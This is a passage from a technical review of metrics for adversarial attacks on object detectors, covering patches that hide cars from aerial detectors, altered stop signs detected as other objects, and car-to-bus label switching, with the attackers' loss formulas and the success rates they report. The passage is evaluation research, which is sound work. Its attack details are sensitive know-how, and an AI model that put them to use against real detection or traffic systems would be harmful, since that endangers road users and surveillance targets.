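The main advantage of a score over a count is that it responds to partial effects. Suppose a car scores 0.90 in every clean frame, and three patches lower this to 0.60, 0.51 and 0.49. The three OSR values are 0.67, 0.57 and 0.54, which correctly shows that the last two patches are almost equally strong. At a threshold of 0.5, the NDR values are 1, 1 and 0. (Whether the step at 0.5 matters in practice is a separate question about thresholds.)

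Attack designers use these gradations to tune their patches. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) varied the weight of a penalty that keeps a patch smooth enough to print. AORR was 33% with no penalty, rose to 81% at a weight of 1, and then fell steadily to 47% at a weight of 40. This curve showed them roughly where the best setting was. Wang and colleagues similarly tried five variations of the defence-aware attack on ARMOR. The variations gave Conf values from 0.48 to 0.66, compared with 0.62 for the original attack.

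Image classifiers show graded effects as well. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) reports how far confidence in the true label fell when a patch was in the worst place on each image. For one patch, the average drop was 0.45 at 10 by 10 pixels, 0.60 at 25 by 25 and 0.62 at 50 by 50. Most of the drop therefore occurred at the smallest size, which a count of flipped labels at the largest size alone would not show.

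Researchers should also need fewer trials to distinguish two patches by comparing average scores than by counting detections. Suppose one patch leaves a car with an average score of 0.40 and another with 0.30, and individual scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher comparing average scores needs about 63 independent observations per patch. A researcher who only counts scores above 0.5 is comparing detection rates of 31% and 16%, and needs about 120 per patch.

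Medical statisticians have long studied the same loss of information. *The use of continuous data versus binary data in MTC models*, on combining the results of clinical trials, warns that turning a measured outcome into success or failure makes real effects harder to detect. *Checking assumptions*, on statistics in health research, reports that in one standard case, splitting a measurement into two groups at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding 36% of the data. The loss grows as the dividing line moves away from the median, and for a strong attack most scores lie well below the detection threshold.

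This matters because physical trials are difficult to run. Du and colleagues needed civil aviation approval to fly their drone, and they could not test every combination of car, lighting and movement. Their 4,699 frames of patched cars in a side street amount to about three minutes of video at 25 frames per second, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the number of independent observations is far smaller than the number of frames. Averaging scores makes better use of such footage than counting does, but three cars is still a small sample.

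### Digital scores as forecasts of physical strength

Du and colleagues printed a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the car's roof and a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, which they laid on the ground around the car. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The strips did better in digital tests on the side street, with an AORR of 0.814 against 0.712 for the roof patch, but the roof patch did better outdoors.

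Woo and Lee revisited this comparison in June 2026 with the same type of detector and the same patch designs, plus a version with strips only on the car's left and right. They measured digital reductions of 85.51% for the strips around the car, 72.59% for the roof patch and 67.43% for the two side strips. Outdoors, they reported ratios of 0.197 to 0.343 for the roof patch in the side street, and 0.429 and 0.748 for the strips. They concluded that the design that works best on a computer may not work best outdoors.

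However, Woo and Lee's outdoor results repeat those of Du and colleagues. The results match row for row, the total frame counts are the same, and the table's caption credits Du and colleagues. The new digital tests support the earlier digital ranking, but the outdoor ranking still depends on the patches that Du and colleagues printed, and the strips were tested outdoors on only two cars.

Du and colleagues' numbers allow a closer check of how well digital scores predict physical ones. If the patch works as well outdoors as on a computer, a car should keep a share of its score equal to 1 minus AORR.

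| Scene and patch | Share of score kept, digital | Share of score kept, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, strips around the car | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, roof | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

The forecast was good for the roof patch in the side street and poor in the other two cases. It also wrongly predicted, from the digital scores, that the roof patch would work better in the car park than in the side street. Two cars filmed parked in sunlight in both places kept more of their score in the car park. The grey car kept 0.51 there against 0.25 in the side street, and the white car kept 0.75 against 0.29.

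Woo and Lee suggest that the strips lost strength outdoors because they depend on exact placement. Their position and scale relative to the car are perfect on a computer, but on the ground a small shift or change of viewpoint alters the pattern the detector sees around the car. A roof patch, by contrast, moves with the car. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it by deliberately shifting the strips, and it doesn't explain the weak results for roof patches in the car park.

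Wang and colleagues' results fit the better case in the table. Their printed roof patch gave nearly the same Conf as the digital one for the retrained detectors (0.38 against 0.36, and 0.75 against 0.73), and a lower Conf for the original detector. These tests were again in the side street. A digital score is therefore reasonable evidence that a roof patch will work outdoors in a similar setting, but weak evidence about which of two designs will work better. A count of digital detections would have the same weakness, because printing, placement and filming cause the gap between digital and physical results.

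### Scores and training losses

Another argument for measuring the score is that it is close to what the attacker minimises. In Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, the attacker's goal is to hide a person who holds a printed board of about 40 by 40 centimetres. The loss is

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}} + L_{\text{obj}}$$

The first two terms favour printable colours and smooth patterns, and $L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. The optimiser changes the patch's pixels to lower the total loss. Du and colleagues adapted this loss for their cars, and Woo and Lee use it too.

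Thys and colleagues compared three versions of the last term of the loss on YOLOv2: objectness alone, the probability of the label "person" alone, and the product of the two. At a threshold of 0.4, the detector still found 26% of people with the objectness patch, 39% with the product patch and 78% with the class patch, compared with 87% with a patch of random noise. The figure for clean images was 100% by definition, because they used the detector's own detections on those images as the correct answers.

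Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023), in *AdvART*, chose the product for patches that had to look like pictures:

$$L_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\big[D^j_{\text{obj}}\,D^j_{\text{cls}}\big]$$

Here $D^j_{\text{obj}}$ is the objectness of box $j$ and $D^j_{\text{cls}}$ is its probability for "person". If the detector's confidence score is the product of the two, the loss is the correct-class score of the most confidently detected person in each image, averaged over images. If every image contains one person, the loss is the average $s_c$ that a researcher would report.

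When an image contains several objects, the loss differs from the measure, Conf. If one car scores 0.9 and another 0.3, the loss uses only the 0.9, while Conf averages both. Minimising the mean score is closer to minimising Conf, and when Wang and colleagues changed the attack on ARMOR to do this instead of minimising the maximum, Conf fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

Woo and Lee give this closeness as their reason for making AORR the main measure. They point out that thresholds, non-maximum suppression and shifts in box position can all affect mAP, whereas AORR shows directly whether the patch weakened the signal that it was optimised to weaken. They report mAP as a check, and describe the two measures as consistent. That is true of the large difference between clean images, with an mAP of 56.22%, and images with any optimised patch. It is not true when optimised patches are compared with each other.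 Woo and Lee made each patch with and without simulated weather in the training images:

| Patch | AORR, no weather | AORR, weather | mAP, no weather | mAP, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.59% | 53.76% | 5.98% | 4.10% |
| Strips around the car | 85.51% | 79.37% | 7.46% | 4.93% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.43% | 66.46% | 10.85% | 5.54% |

A strong attack has a high AORR and a low mAP. Training with simulated weather made every patch weaker by AORR but stronger by mAP. Woo and Lee conclude from the AORR results that it doesn't help. The roof patch trained with simulated weather is the weakest of the six by AORR and the strongest by mAP. The results conflict in the same way when the test images also contain simulated weather.

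The disagreement may arise partly because AORR follows only the scores of boxes on cars, while mAP also falls when a patch causes false alarms or moves a box too far from its car. Woo and Lee do not investigate it. Du and colleagues found that AP and AORR agreed about simulated weather, so the measures don't always conflict. But the claim that weather training doesn't help is safe only when the effect is measured by the attacker's own objective, the fall in objectness. Guesmi and colleagues, whose loss is almost exactly a correct-class score, chose to report mAP and a success rate.

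### Objectness is not the same as confidence

One objection is that much of this evidence treats objectness and confidence as the same score. Wang and colleagues describe Conf as "also known as objectness score", and Woo and Lee move between the two terms. In YOLOv3, the confidence score for a class is objectness multiplied by the class probability. If a box has an objectness of 0.9 and an attack lowers only its car probability, to 0.4, the car score falls to 0.36 but a measure based on objectness does not change.

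Wang and colleagues report Conf for both YOLOv3 and YOLO11, but YOLO11 has no objectness output, and they don't explain which output they used instead. They probably used the class score, since it is the model's only confidence score. If the YOLOv3 values are objectness alone, the two sets of results measure different things. Woo and Lee avoid this problem by using only YOLOv3, which they chose partly because it predicts objectness explicitly. However, neither their loss nor their measure can be applied unchanged to detectors without that output.

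A large enough fall in objectness hides the object under every label, but a low correct-class score, as with the stop sign, can mean either suppression or mislabelling. Guesmi and colleagues similarly say that lowering objectness prevents detection, while lowering the class probability makes the detector mistake a person for, say, a dog.

Thys and colleagues found that minimising the class score tended to switch "person" to another label. One patch made with the product loss came to look like a teddy bear, and "teddy bear" outscored "person". For a person relabelled in this way, $s_c$ would be low and objectness could still be high. A researcher might conclude from $s_c$ alone that the person had become invisible, or from objectness alone that the attack had failed.

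The aerial studies are less exposed to this problem. Their detectors were trained to find cars, and if "car" is the only label, there is no wrong label to switch to and the class probability adds little to objectness. The attackers also wanted only to hide the cars, and Du and colleagues state that they were not interested in misclassification. A person detector trained on COCO, by contrast, has 79 other labels, so a low score for "person" does not show whether a surveillance system would receive no detection or a confident detection of another class, such as "teddy bear".

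## The case for also measuring the wrong label and the chosen label

The argument for also measuring the best-wrong-class score ($s_w$) and the target-class score ($s_t$) is that a measure of attack strength has to match the attacker's aim. An intruder who wants to pass a camera unnoticed has failed if the detector reports a teddy bear in place of a person. An attacker who wants the object mislabelled needs a high $s_w$, and one who wants a particular label needs a high $s_t$. For example, a driver who wants a traffic camera to take a car for a bus succeeds only if the detector reports "bus".

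### Where the lost confidence goes

The softmax scores of a box sum to 1, so an attack that lowers the "stop sign" score by 0.7 raises the combined score of the wrong labels and background by 0.7. A high best-wrong-class score ($s_w$) shows that most of this went to one label. A low $s_w$ suggests that most went to background, although COCO's 79 wrong labels could share the 0.7 at less than 0.01 each. The detector would list nothing in either case. Independent sigmoid scores don't have to sum to 1, so the correct-class score ($s_c$) can fall without any other label's score rising, which makes it an even worse guide to $s_w$.

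*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) shows the difference in drive-by tests of printed stop signs at a car park. The signs were made to attack a Faster R-CNN detector trained on COCO. The optimiser pasted the sign onto varied backgrounds at random sizes, positions and rotations, so that the pattern would work from different views, and simultaneously pushed the classification of all the proposed regions towards a wrong label. It could change only the red part of the sign, so people could still read the white lettering. One sign was meant to be detected as a person, another as a sports ball, and the third had no chosen label.

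Chen and colleagues then drove slowly towards each sign from about 200 feet away and ran the detector on every frame of the video, ignoring detections below 0.30. An ordinary stop sign stood beside the altered one, and the detector found the ordinary sign in every frame.

| Altered sign | Frames | "Stop sign" | Chosen label | Another wrong label only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
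| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 161 | 0 | 284 |
| No chosen label | 367 | 0 | – | 6 (bird) | 361 |

The detector reported the altered signs as stop signs in only one of 1,217 frames, so all three attacks were close to perfect by the correct-class score. But it reported the person sign as a person in 47% of frames, and it failed to detect the sign with no chosen label in 98%. A car that brakes for pedestrians might well have stopped for the person sign and driven past the other.

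The sign with no chosen label had behaved quite differently indoors. Chen and colleagues photographed it from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. The detector's top label was "clock" at nine of them, with a score of 0.99 at seven of those nine. So the same sign caused mostly mislabelling indoors and almost only suppression in the other test. Distance is probably part of the reason, since all the "clock" readings came from within 20 feet. Reporting only $s_c$ would have hidden this change, because it would have been low in both tests.

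Digital attacks show the same contrast. Chow and colleagues counted how many objects YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN reported at different confidence thresholds. Their vanishing attack cut the number sharply at every threshold, while their mislabelling attacks left it almost the same as on clean images. The detectors therefore gave wrong labels with about the same confidence as before.

### When the wrong label is almost right

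The main weakness of the best-wrong-class score is that it treats all wrong labels alike. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) shows an attack that made an SSD detector label an oven as a microwave with 0.96 confidence. The score $s_w$ would be the same if the detector had labelled the oven as a giraffe with 0.96 confidence. Attacks without a chosen label may often produce a similar label, such as microwave for oven, because the most similar wrong label is usually the easiest to reach.

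Some of this confusion occurs even without an optimised attack. *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (Shapira, Bitton and colleagues, 2022) describes a patch placed on a car's bonnet to make detectors report a bus. For comparison, the paper also tests patches of randomly coloured pixels, which switched between 4.2% and 13.3% of cars to "bus", depending on the video clip. With a random patch, YOLOv3 reported 40.6% of the cars as both a car and a bus. On that detector, a high "bus" score on a patched car is therefore weak evidence that anyone optimised the patch. Comparing the change in $s_w$ with the change under a random patch removes most of this problem.

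It doesn't remove the question of harm. One remedy is to choose a group $G$ of labels that the system treats alike, including the true one, and to take the best wrong label from outside it:

$$s_w^{G}(x) = \max_{k \notin G} s_k(x)$$

Suppose a patched car scores 0.20 for "car", 0.65 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bench". The ordinary $s_w$ is 0.65, which suggests a successful attack. If all vehicles are put in one group, $s_w^G$ is only 0.10. The correct-class score should then also be the highest score in the group, 0.65, and the detector still finds a vehicle.

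Choosing the groups is difficult because they have to reflect what the system does with each label. Cars and buses look alike, and a self-driving car can treat them as the same thing when deciding whether to brake. But Shapira and colleagues had in mind a traffic system that gives buses and emergency vehicles priority at the lights. For that system, confusing a car with a bus is the whole harm, and grouping labels by likeness would hide it from the results. Researchers who cannot know how the labels will be used can at least name the leading wrong label next to its score, so that readers can apply their own groups.

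### Whether the chosen label arrived

A targeted attack can fail while every general measure of damage is high. In the indoor photographs by Chen and colleagues, the person sign and the sports-ball sign suppressed the true label equally well, with "stop sign" the top label at only one of the 15 positions for each. The detector labelled the person sign "person" at 13 positions, but it labelled the sports-ball sign "sports ball" at only six and "cake" at eight. Neither $s_c$ nor $s_w$ would have shown that the sports-ball sign produced the wrong target more often than the intended one.

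Chen and colleagues counted a targeted attack as successful when the chosen label had the highest score of all the detected labels, even if the detector also reported the true label. In a separate count on the same photographs, the detector found a stop sign at 0.30 or more in three of the 15 images of the person sign, although "stop sign" was the top label in only one. In the other two, it must have labeled the sign both as a person and, with a lower score, as a stop sign. The reported success rate of 87% counts these two images as successes. If the attacker also needs the stop sign to disappear, the rate is 11 out of 15, or 73%. Readers therefore need the correct-class score to interpret the target-class score.

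Chow and colleagues varied how hard the chosen label was to reach. For each object, they picked either the wrong label with the highest confidence on the clean image or the one with the lowest. In one photograph of a person and a dog, attacks using the most likely wrong labels made the detector label the person as a dog and the dog as a cat, while attacks using the least likely ones made it label both as aeroplanes. On five detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, they measured the share of objects that received the chosen label and the share that received any wrong label. Both measures counted an object only if its box stayed in place.

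When the attack aimed for the least likely label, almost every object received some wrong label on all five detectors, but fewer than 80% received the chosen one. Unchosen wrong labels were much less common when the attack aimed for the most likely label. Yet mAP was slightly lower for the least likely label in all six pairings of detector and dataset. A lower mAP normally means a stronger attack, so by this measure the attack that missed its chosen label more often looks better. For YOLOv3, mAP was 2.80% with the least likely label and 3.15% with the most likely on PASCAL VOC, and 0.76% and 5.43% respectively on COCO.

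A score for "suitcase" would likewise have settled what became of the car in the experiment by Phute and colleagues.

### Raising one score without losing the object

Shapira and colleagues found that lowering the correct-class score too quickly can spoil a steering attack. If the "car" score of a box drops before its "bus" score has risen, the box falls below the confidence threshold and disappears, and the optimiser has nothing left to relabel. They therefore gave the two aims separate terms in the loss:

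$$L = \lambda_1\, \ell_{\text{car}} + (1-\lambda_1)\, \ell_{\text{bus}} + \lambda_2\, \ell_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term is the average of $-\log(1-p_{\text{car}})$ over the boxes that the detector still labels "car". The second is the average of $-\log p_{\text{bus}}$ over all the boxes that overlap the car, whatever their label. The last term keeps the patch smooth enough to print. With $\lambda_1 = 0.2$, raising the "bus" score counts four times as much as lowering the "car" score.

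They trained the patch on 1,500 frames from a road camera and tested it against YOLOv5 on 1,084 cars in 500 other frames. It switched 94.6% of the cars to "bus". They also report that 12.2% of the cars were "double detections", which the detector lists as both a car and a bus. The two shares add up to 106.8%, so at least 6.8% of the cars counted as switched even though the detector still listed them as cars. With the random patch, 7.1% of the cars were double detections but only 4.2% switched, so some double detections didn't count as switches. Both results would be consistent with counting a car as switched when "bus" scores higher than "car", even if the detector still lists it as a car.

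The overlap grew in physical tests. On the bonnet of a toy car, the printed patch had a success rate of 95.9%, with 7.5% double detections. On the door, the success rate was similar, at 94.2%, but double detections rose to 33.3%. By the same arithmetic, the detector reported both a car and a bus in at least 27.5% of these frames. A traffic system that uses the whole list of detections might give the vehicle priority or flag the contradiction.

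In one variation, they trained the patch only on the boxes that the detector currently labelled "car", as earlier patch attacks had done with "person". The success rate dropped from 94.6% to 55.3%, and double detections rose to 42.6%. Under per-label NMS, one remaining "car" box is enough to keep a "car" detection in the output alongside the new "bus" detection. An attack that raises $s_t$ on most boxes but misses a few can therefore leave both $s_t$ and $s_c$ high.

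### Damage and control

Heavy noise lowers the score of the true label on almost any image but rarely produces a particular wrong label, so the target-class score is better evidence that the attacker was in control. Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024) report both scores in *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, though for an image classifier rather than a detector. They used 1,210 pictures of 121 three-dimensional objects, each seen from ten viewpoints. They made the perturbations with half of the pictures and tested them on the other half.

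Their method, VIAP, looks for a single perturbation that works from many viewpoints. They compared it with the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps. The untargeted versions were designed only to lower the true label's score, and the targeted versions to raise the score of a label drawn at random from the classifier's 1,000. The table gives average softmax scores on the unseen pictures. The strength $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation.

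| Strength $\epsilon$ | True label, BIM | True label, VIAP | Chosen label, BIM | Chosen label, VIAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 5 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| 50 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

From a strength of 5 upwards, the true-label score is too close to zero to rank the attacks, while the chosen-label score still differs between them by a factor of about three. The chosen-label score also falls again at the highest strength, presumably because the perturbation damages the picture so badly that the classifier no longer detects the chosen label reliably either. Because the true-label score stays near zero, it would make the strongest perturbation look as effective as any other.

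The contrast is most extreme for FGSM, a one-step attack. At a strength of 50, its untargeted version cut confidence in the true label to below 0.001 on unseen pictures, while its targeted version left confidence in the chosen label at 0.00 at every strength. However, the targeted formula that Green and colleagues print has a plus sign where it needs a minus, so it moves the picture away from the chosen label. If their code follows the formula, the zeros reflect this mistake rather than a weakness of the method.

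The two halves of the table also come from different perturbations, because Green and colleagues give the true-label score only for untargeted attacks and the chosen-label score only for targeted ones. When a targeted attack raised the chosen label's score to 0.25, we therefore cannot tell how much of the remaining confidence was on the true label and how much was on other labels.

### The chosen label's score before the attack

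If a detector already gives an oven a small probability of being a microwave, it seems natural that an attacker could change its label to "microwave" more easily than to "giraffe". Li and Shafto tested this on five detectors with an unusual attack. They changed the pixels of one object to affect another that did not overlap it, so that the attacker could deny intending harm. In the mislabelling version, they chose the intended label at random. They ran each combination of detector and attack on 4,000 sampled COCO images, using only objects that the detector had identified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.3.

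They took the intended label's probability from the original image, before the attack. It is the clean value of $s_t$, and so it measures how easy the task looks and says nothing about what the attack achieved. For each detector they fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log q + \beta_2 s + \beta_3\, s \log q$$

Here $P$ is the probability of success, $q$ is the clean probability of the intended label, and $s$ is the clean confidence in the predicted label. Including $s$ matters because $q$ tends to be higher when the detector is less confident in its predicted label. An asterisk marks coefficients significant at the 5% level.

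| Detector | $\beta_1$ (intended label) | $\beta_3$ (interaction) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | −0.202* | 0.363* |
| SSD | 0.058 | 0.144* |
| RetinaNet | 0.683* | −0.842 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.018 | −0.165 |
| Cascade R-CNN | −0.022 | 0.094 |

Before this control, attacks seemed to succeed more often when the intended label started with a higher probability. With the control, $\beta_1$ was significantly positive only for RetinaNet, and it was significantly negative for YOLOv3. Li and Shafto call the results mixed and conclude that the intended label's probability mostly doesn't predict success.

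The interaction terms weaken that conclusion for two detectors. The effect of $\log q$ is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 s$, so $\beta_1$ alone describes an object that the detector found with zero confidence, and the experiment contained no such objects. For YOLOv3 the combined effect is negative below a confidence of about 0.56 and positive above it. At a confidence of 0.9, an intended label that starts ten times as probable raises the odds of success by about a third for YOLOv3 and by about half for SSD. These are modest effects, but the starting probability does seem to matter on those detectors when the object is one they were sure of. (The calculation assumes that confidence entered the regression as a plain score between 0 and 1.)

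The definition of success matters more. Li and Shafto counted an attack as successful if it disrupted the object, whether or not the intended label appeared. In one of their examples of a successful mislabelling attack, a person vanished from the output of Cascade R-CNN. There is little reason to expect the starting probability of "microwave" to predict whether an oven disappears. This may be why their result looks so different from that of Chow and colleagues, who required the chosen label to appear and found the least likely label harder to reach. The regressions are therefore poor evidence against measuring $s_t$ after an attack, because Li and Shafto's definition of success left it out.

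### One object with several aims

Some recent attacks have a different aim for each viewing direction. *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tampers with scenes made by 3D Gaussian splatting, which stores a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs and can render it from any viewpoint. Each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction, normally to reproduce reflections and shading. The attack uses this variation to hide several appearances in one object. In the main example, a car appears as a suitcase from above and displays a stop sign from behind, while from another viewpoint the confidence in "car" simply decreases.

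For each hidden appearance, the attacker chooses a reference direction and an angle $\delta$ around it, uses an image generator to edit the pictures rendered from within that region, and retrains the scene on them. The training set also includes unedited pictures from all other directions, because otherwise the hidden appearance would spread into neighbouring viewpoints, where the car should look normal.

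No single score works for such an object, because the attacker wants different labels from different directions. The attack succeeds if the "suitcase" score is high from above and the "stop sign" score is high from behind. From most other directions, the attacker wants the detector to keep detecting a car, so a high correct-class score means success. An average over all viewpoints would mix these aims and make a well-hidden attack look weak, because the car scores normally from nearly everywhere. The scores have to be averaged within each region, with that region's chosen label as $t$.

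The attack also doesn't use a detector during optimisation. Its loss compares pictures with pictures, and Hull and colleagues run YOLO models, Faster R-CNN and DETR on the result only afterwards. A rise in $s_t$ would therefore be independent evidence that the hidden appearance works on a detector, whereas the white-box attacks above directly optimise the scores that the researcher later reports.

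If the back of a car displays a picture of a stop sign, a detector that reports a stop sign has described the picture correctly, so it is less clear that the detector has made a mistake. Chen and colleagues faced the same objection in 2018. One of their sports-ball signs looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball in its upper right corner, and in the drive-by test the detector put its "sports ball" box on that part of the sign. They admit that this might seem unfair, but argue that attackers are free to do it. Researchers can partly address this by requiring the box with the chosen label to overlap the whole object, as Chow and colleagues do. A small box on a painted ball would then not count as a relabelled sign.

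Some chosen appearances have no target-class score. Hull and colleagues turn a stop sign into a 50 speed-limit sign. COCO has no label for speed limits, so a detector trained on it can show only that the "stop sign" score has fallen and which other label's score, if any, has risen.

### Does a higher target-class score mean a stronger attack?

A higher $s_t$ brings the attack closer to its aim until the chosen label wins and clears the threshold. After that, software that reads only the list of labels receives the same answer at 0.60 as at 0.99. The extra confidence could still help the attack withstand changes in distance, angle or light, as Carlini and Wagner's $\kappa$ makes an adversarial image less fragile.

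Chen and colleagues' indoor photographs give little support for ranking attacks by the winning score. When the detector gave the sports-ball sign its chosen label, the score averaged 0.79. The person sign averaged 0.61 but received its chosen label more than twice as often. Which sign is stronger depends on the score threshold. The table shows the number of positions, out of 15, at which the chosen label was the top label and scored at or above the threshold.

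| Threshold | Person sign | Sports-ball sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 4 |

Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 0.30 instead of the software's default of 0.50 and describe this as the stricter test for the attacker. It is stricter for an attack that tries to hide the sign, because the true label's score has to fall further. But it is more lenient for an attack that tries to make the detector report a chosen label, since that label's score only has to reach 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.50 lowers the person sign's targeted success rate from 87% to 60%.

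An average taken only over successes can mislead in another way. Chen and colleagues also printed a less conspicuous version of each sign, which they call low-confidence. The low-confidence sports-ball sign was detected as its target label at four positions, compared with six for the conspicuous one, but its average score at those positions was higher (0.85 compared with 0.79). It succeeded only in favorable conditions, where it scored well. A fair comparison needs $s_t$ at all 15 positions, including those where another label won, but Chen and colleagues recorded only the score of the top label.

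Green and colleagues tested more directly whether extra confidence improves robustness, because they measured the chosen label's score on the pictures used to make the perturbation and on new viewpoints.

| Strength $\epsilon$ | BIM, training pictures | VIAP, training pictures | BIM, new pictures | VIAP, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
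| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

At the two lower strengths, BIM had a higher chosen-label score than VIAP on the training pictures but a lower one on new pictures. At a strength of 5, both methods scored 0.97 in training, but VIAP scored three times as high as BIM on pictures from new viewpoints. BIM's training score was the same at strengths of 1 and 5, while its score on new pictures rose from 0.04 to 0.25. A softmax score cannot exceed 1, so training scores this high have almost no room to reflect such differences.

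High confidence in a wrong label did not predict how well the stop signs worked on other detectors either. The sign with no chosen label had produced the highest scores indoors, with "clock" at 0.99 in seven photographs. But when Chen and colleagues ran the same 15 photographs through seven other detectors, each still found a stop sign in at least 12. The person sign, whose chosen label never scored above 0.93 and often scored about 0.5, worked better on the other detectors, three of which found a stop sign in four photographs or fewer. With only three signs, this could be due to chance differences between the patterns. Still, measuring $s_t$ from a new viewpoint or on a new detector is a better test of whether an attack works there than a very high score under the original conditions.

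## The case for counting outcomes instead of reading scores

The main argument for judging attacks by counting lost or mislabelled objects is that an attack matters only if it changes the boxes a detector reports, because a car's braking system or a burglar alarm acts on those boxes. If a pedestrian's score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 and the software keeps every detection above 0.50, a car that brakes for any reported pedestrian will brake as before.

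Ranking attacks by average score can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a detector finds 100 pedestrians, each with a score of 0.90, and the threshold is 0.50. One attack lowers every score to 0.55. Another lowers 30 of the scores to 0.05 and leaves the other 70 unchanged. The average correct-class score falls by 0.35 under the first attack and by about 0.26 under the second, so the first looks stronger, even though it hides nobody and the second hides 30 pedestrians.

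Researchers who count outcomes have not agreed on what to count. Smith, Muto and colleagues wrote in *Metrics for evaluating adversarial attack patterns* (2022) that the field had not yet codified measures for comparing attack patterns. Four years later, Winter and colleagues found that studies still chose measures to suit their own aims, such as a success rate in one and a drop in mAP in another.

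### The main counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked objects for which a stated success condition holds. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, describe the usual version, in which an attack succeeds if no reported box has both the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. With $M$ objects, of which the detector still finds $TP$,

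$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP}{M}$$

The false-negative rate in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues is the share of objects that the detector misses:

$$\text{FNR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}$$

Every object is either found or missed, so $FN + TP = M$ and the two formulas give the same number. The results differ in practice when researchers use different lists of objects. Cao and colleagues use the detector's own detections on the clean image, so their ASR starts at zero. With hand-drawn boxes, the false-negative rate is usually above zero even before the attack.

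Neither rate separates suppression from mislabelling, because a stop sign reported as an umbrella counts as a missed stop sign. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a rise in the false-positive rate can reveal mislabelled and invented objects. But that rate is hard to define for a detector, because its denominator includes true negatives, and a picture has no definite number of places where an object is absent.

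The drop in mAP is the clean value minus the attacked value:

$$\Delta\text{mAP} = \text{mAP}(\text{clean}) - \text{mAP}(\text{attacked})$$

For suppression, Nguyen and colleagues also list two "blind degree" measures, which they take from work on an attack named U-DOS. Let $n_i(\tau)$ be the number of objects that the detector reports in image $i$ with a confidence above $\tau$. Over $N$ images,

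$$B_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[n_i(\tau) \ge 1], \qquad B_{\text{instance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i(\tau)$$

The image-level blind degree is the share of images with at least one detection, and the instance-level blind degree is the average number of detections per image. The name is confusing because a strong attack gives a low blind degree. Neither definition includes labels, so both measures can stay the same if an attack turns every "stop sign" into an "umbrella" with a score above $\tau$.

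These measures can give very different results for the same attack. Suppose each test image shows five people, and an attack makes the detector miss four of them. ASR is 80%, and the instance-level blind degree falls from 5 to 1. The image-level blind degree stays at 1, because the detector still finds someone in every image. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a "fooling ratio", the share of images on which an attack succeeds. One study they cite counts an attack as successful only if it removes every box from the image, and by that rule the ratio here would be 0%.

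### Why a drop in mAP is not a drop in confidence

AP depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all of them left it unchanged in the earlier example of two real dogs and one false detection. This holds only if no threshold removes any detections before AP is computed. The table shows the same example after adding a threshold, and then a new false alarm.

| Effect of the attack | Real dogs | False dogs | AP |
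|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Halves every score, no threshold | 0.45, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Halves every score, threshold of 0.40 | 0.45 | none | 0.50 |
| Adds a false dog at 0.95 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.70 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, AP falls to the same value for different reasons. Halving the scores pushes a real dog's score below the threshold, while adding the false alarm leaves both real dogs on the list with their scores unchanged. A researcher who sees only the fall from 0.83 to 0.50 cannot tell whether the detector became less confident about any real dog.

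### People covered by badly fitting boxes

Cao and colleagues argue that mAP and ASR both overstate the danger of patches worn by pedestrians. A patch can break one well-fitting box into several smaller ones, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the hand-drawn box. It can also leave a single box that covers only the upper body. If that box covers exactly the top 40% of the hand-drawn one, its IoU is 0.4, and the person counts as missed under both measures. These poorly fitting boxes also count as false alarms, which lowers mAP further. Yet a car would probably still slow down for a pedestrian it had only partly detected.

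They trace the problem to the way attackers train patches. Most patch attacks minimise confidence and ignore the position of the box. Training then lowers the scores of the boxes that fit best, and a smaller box with a moderate score can survive NMS in their place. The correct-class score has the same weakness if the researcher reads it only from boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5, because it would be close to zero even though the detector still reports a person.

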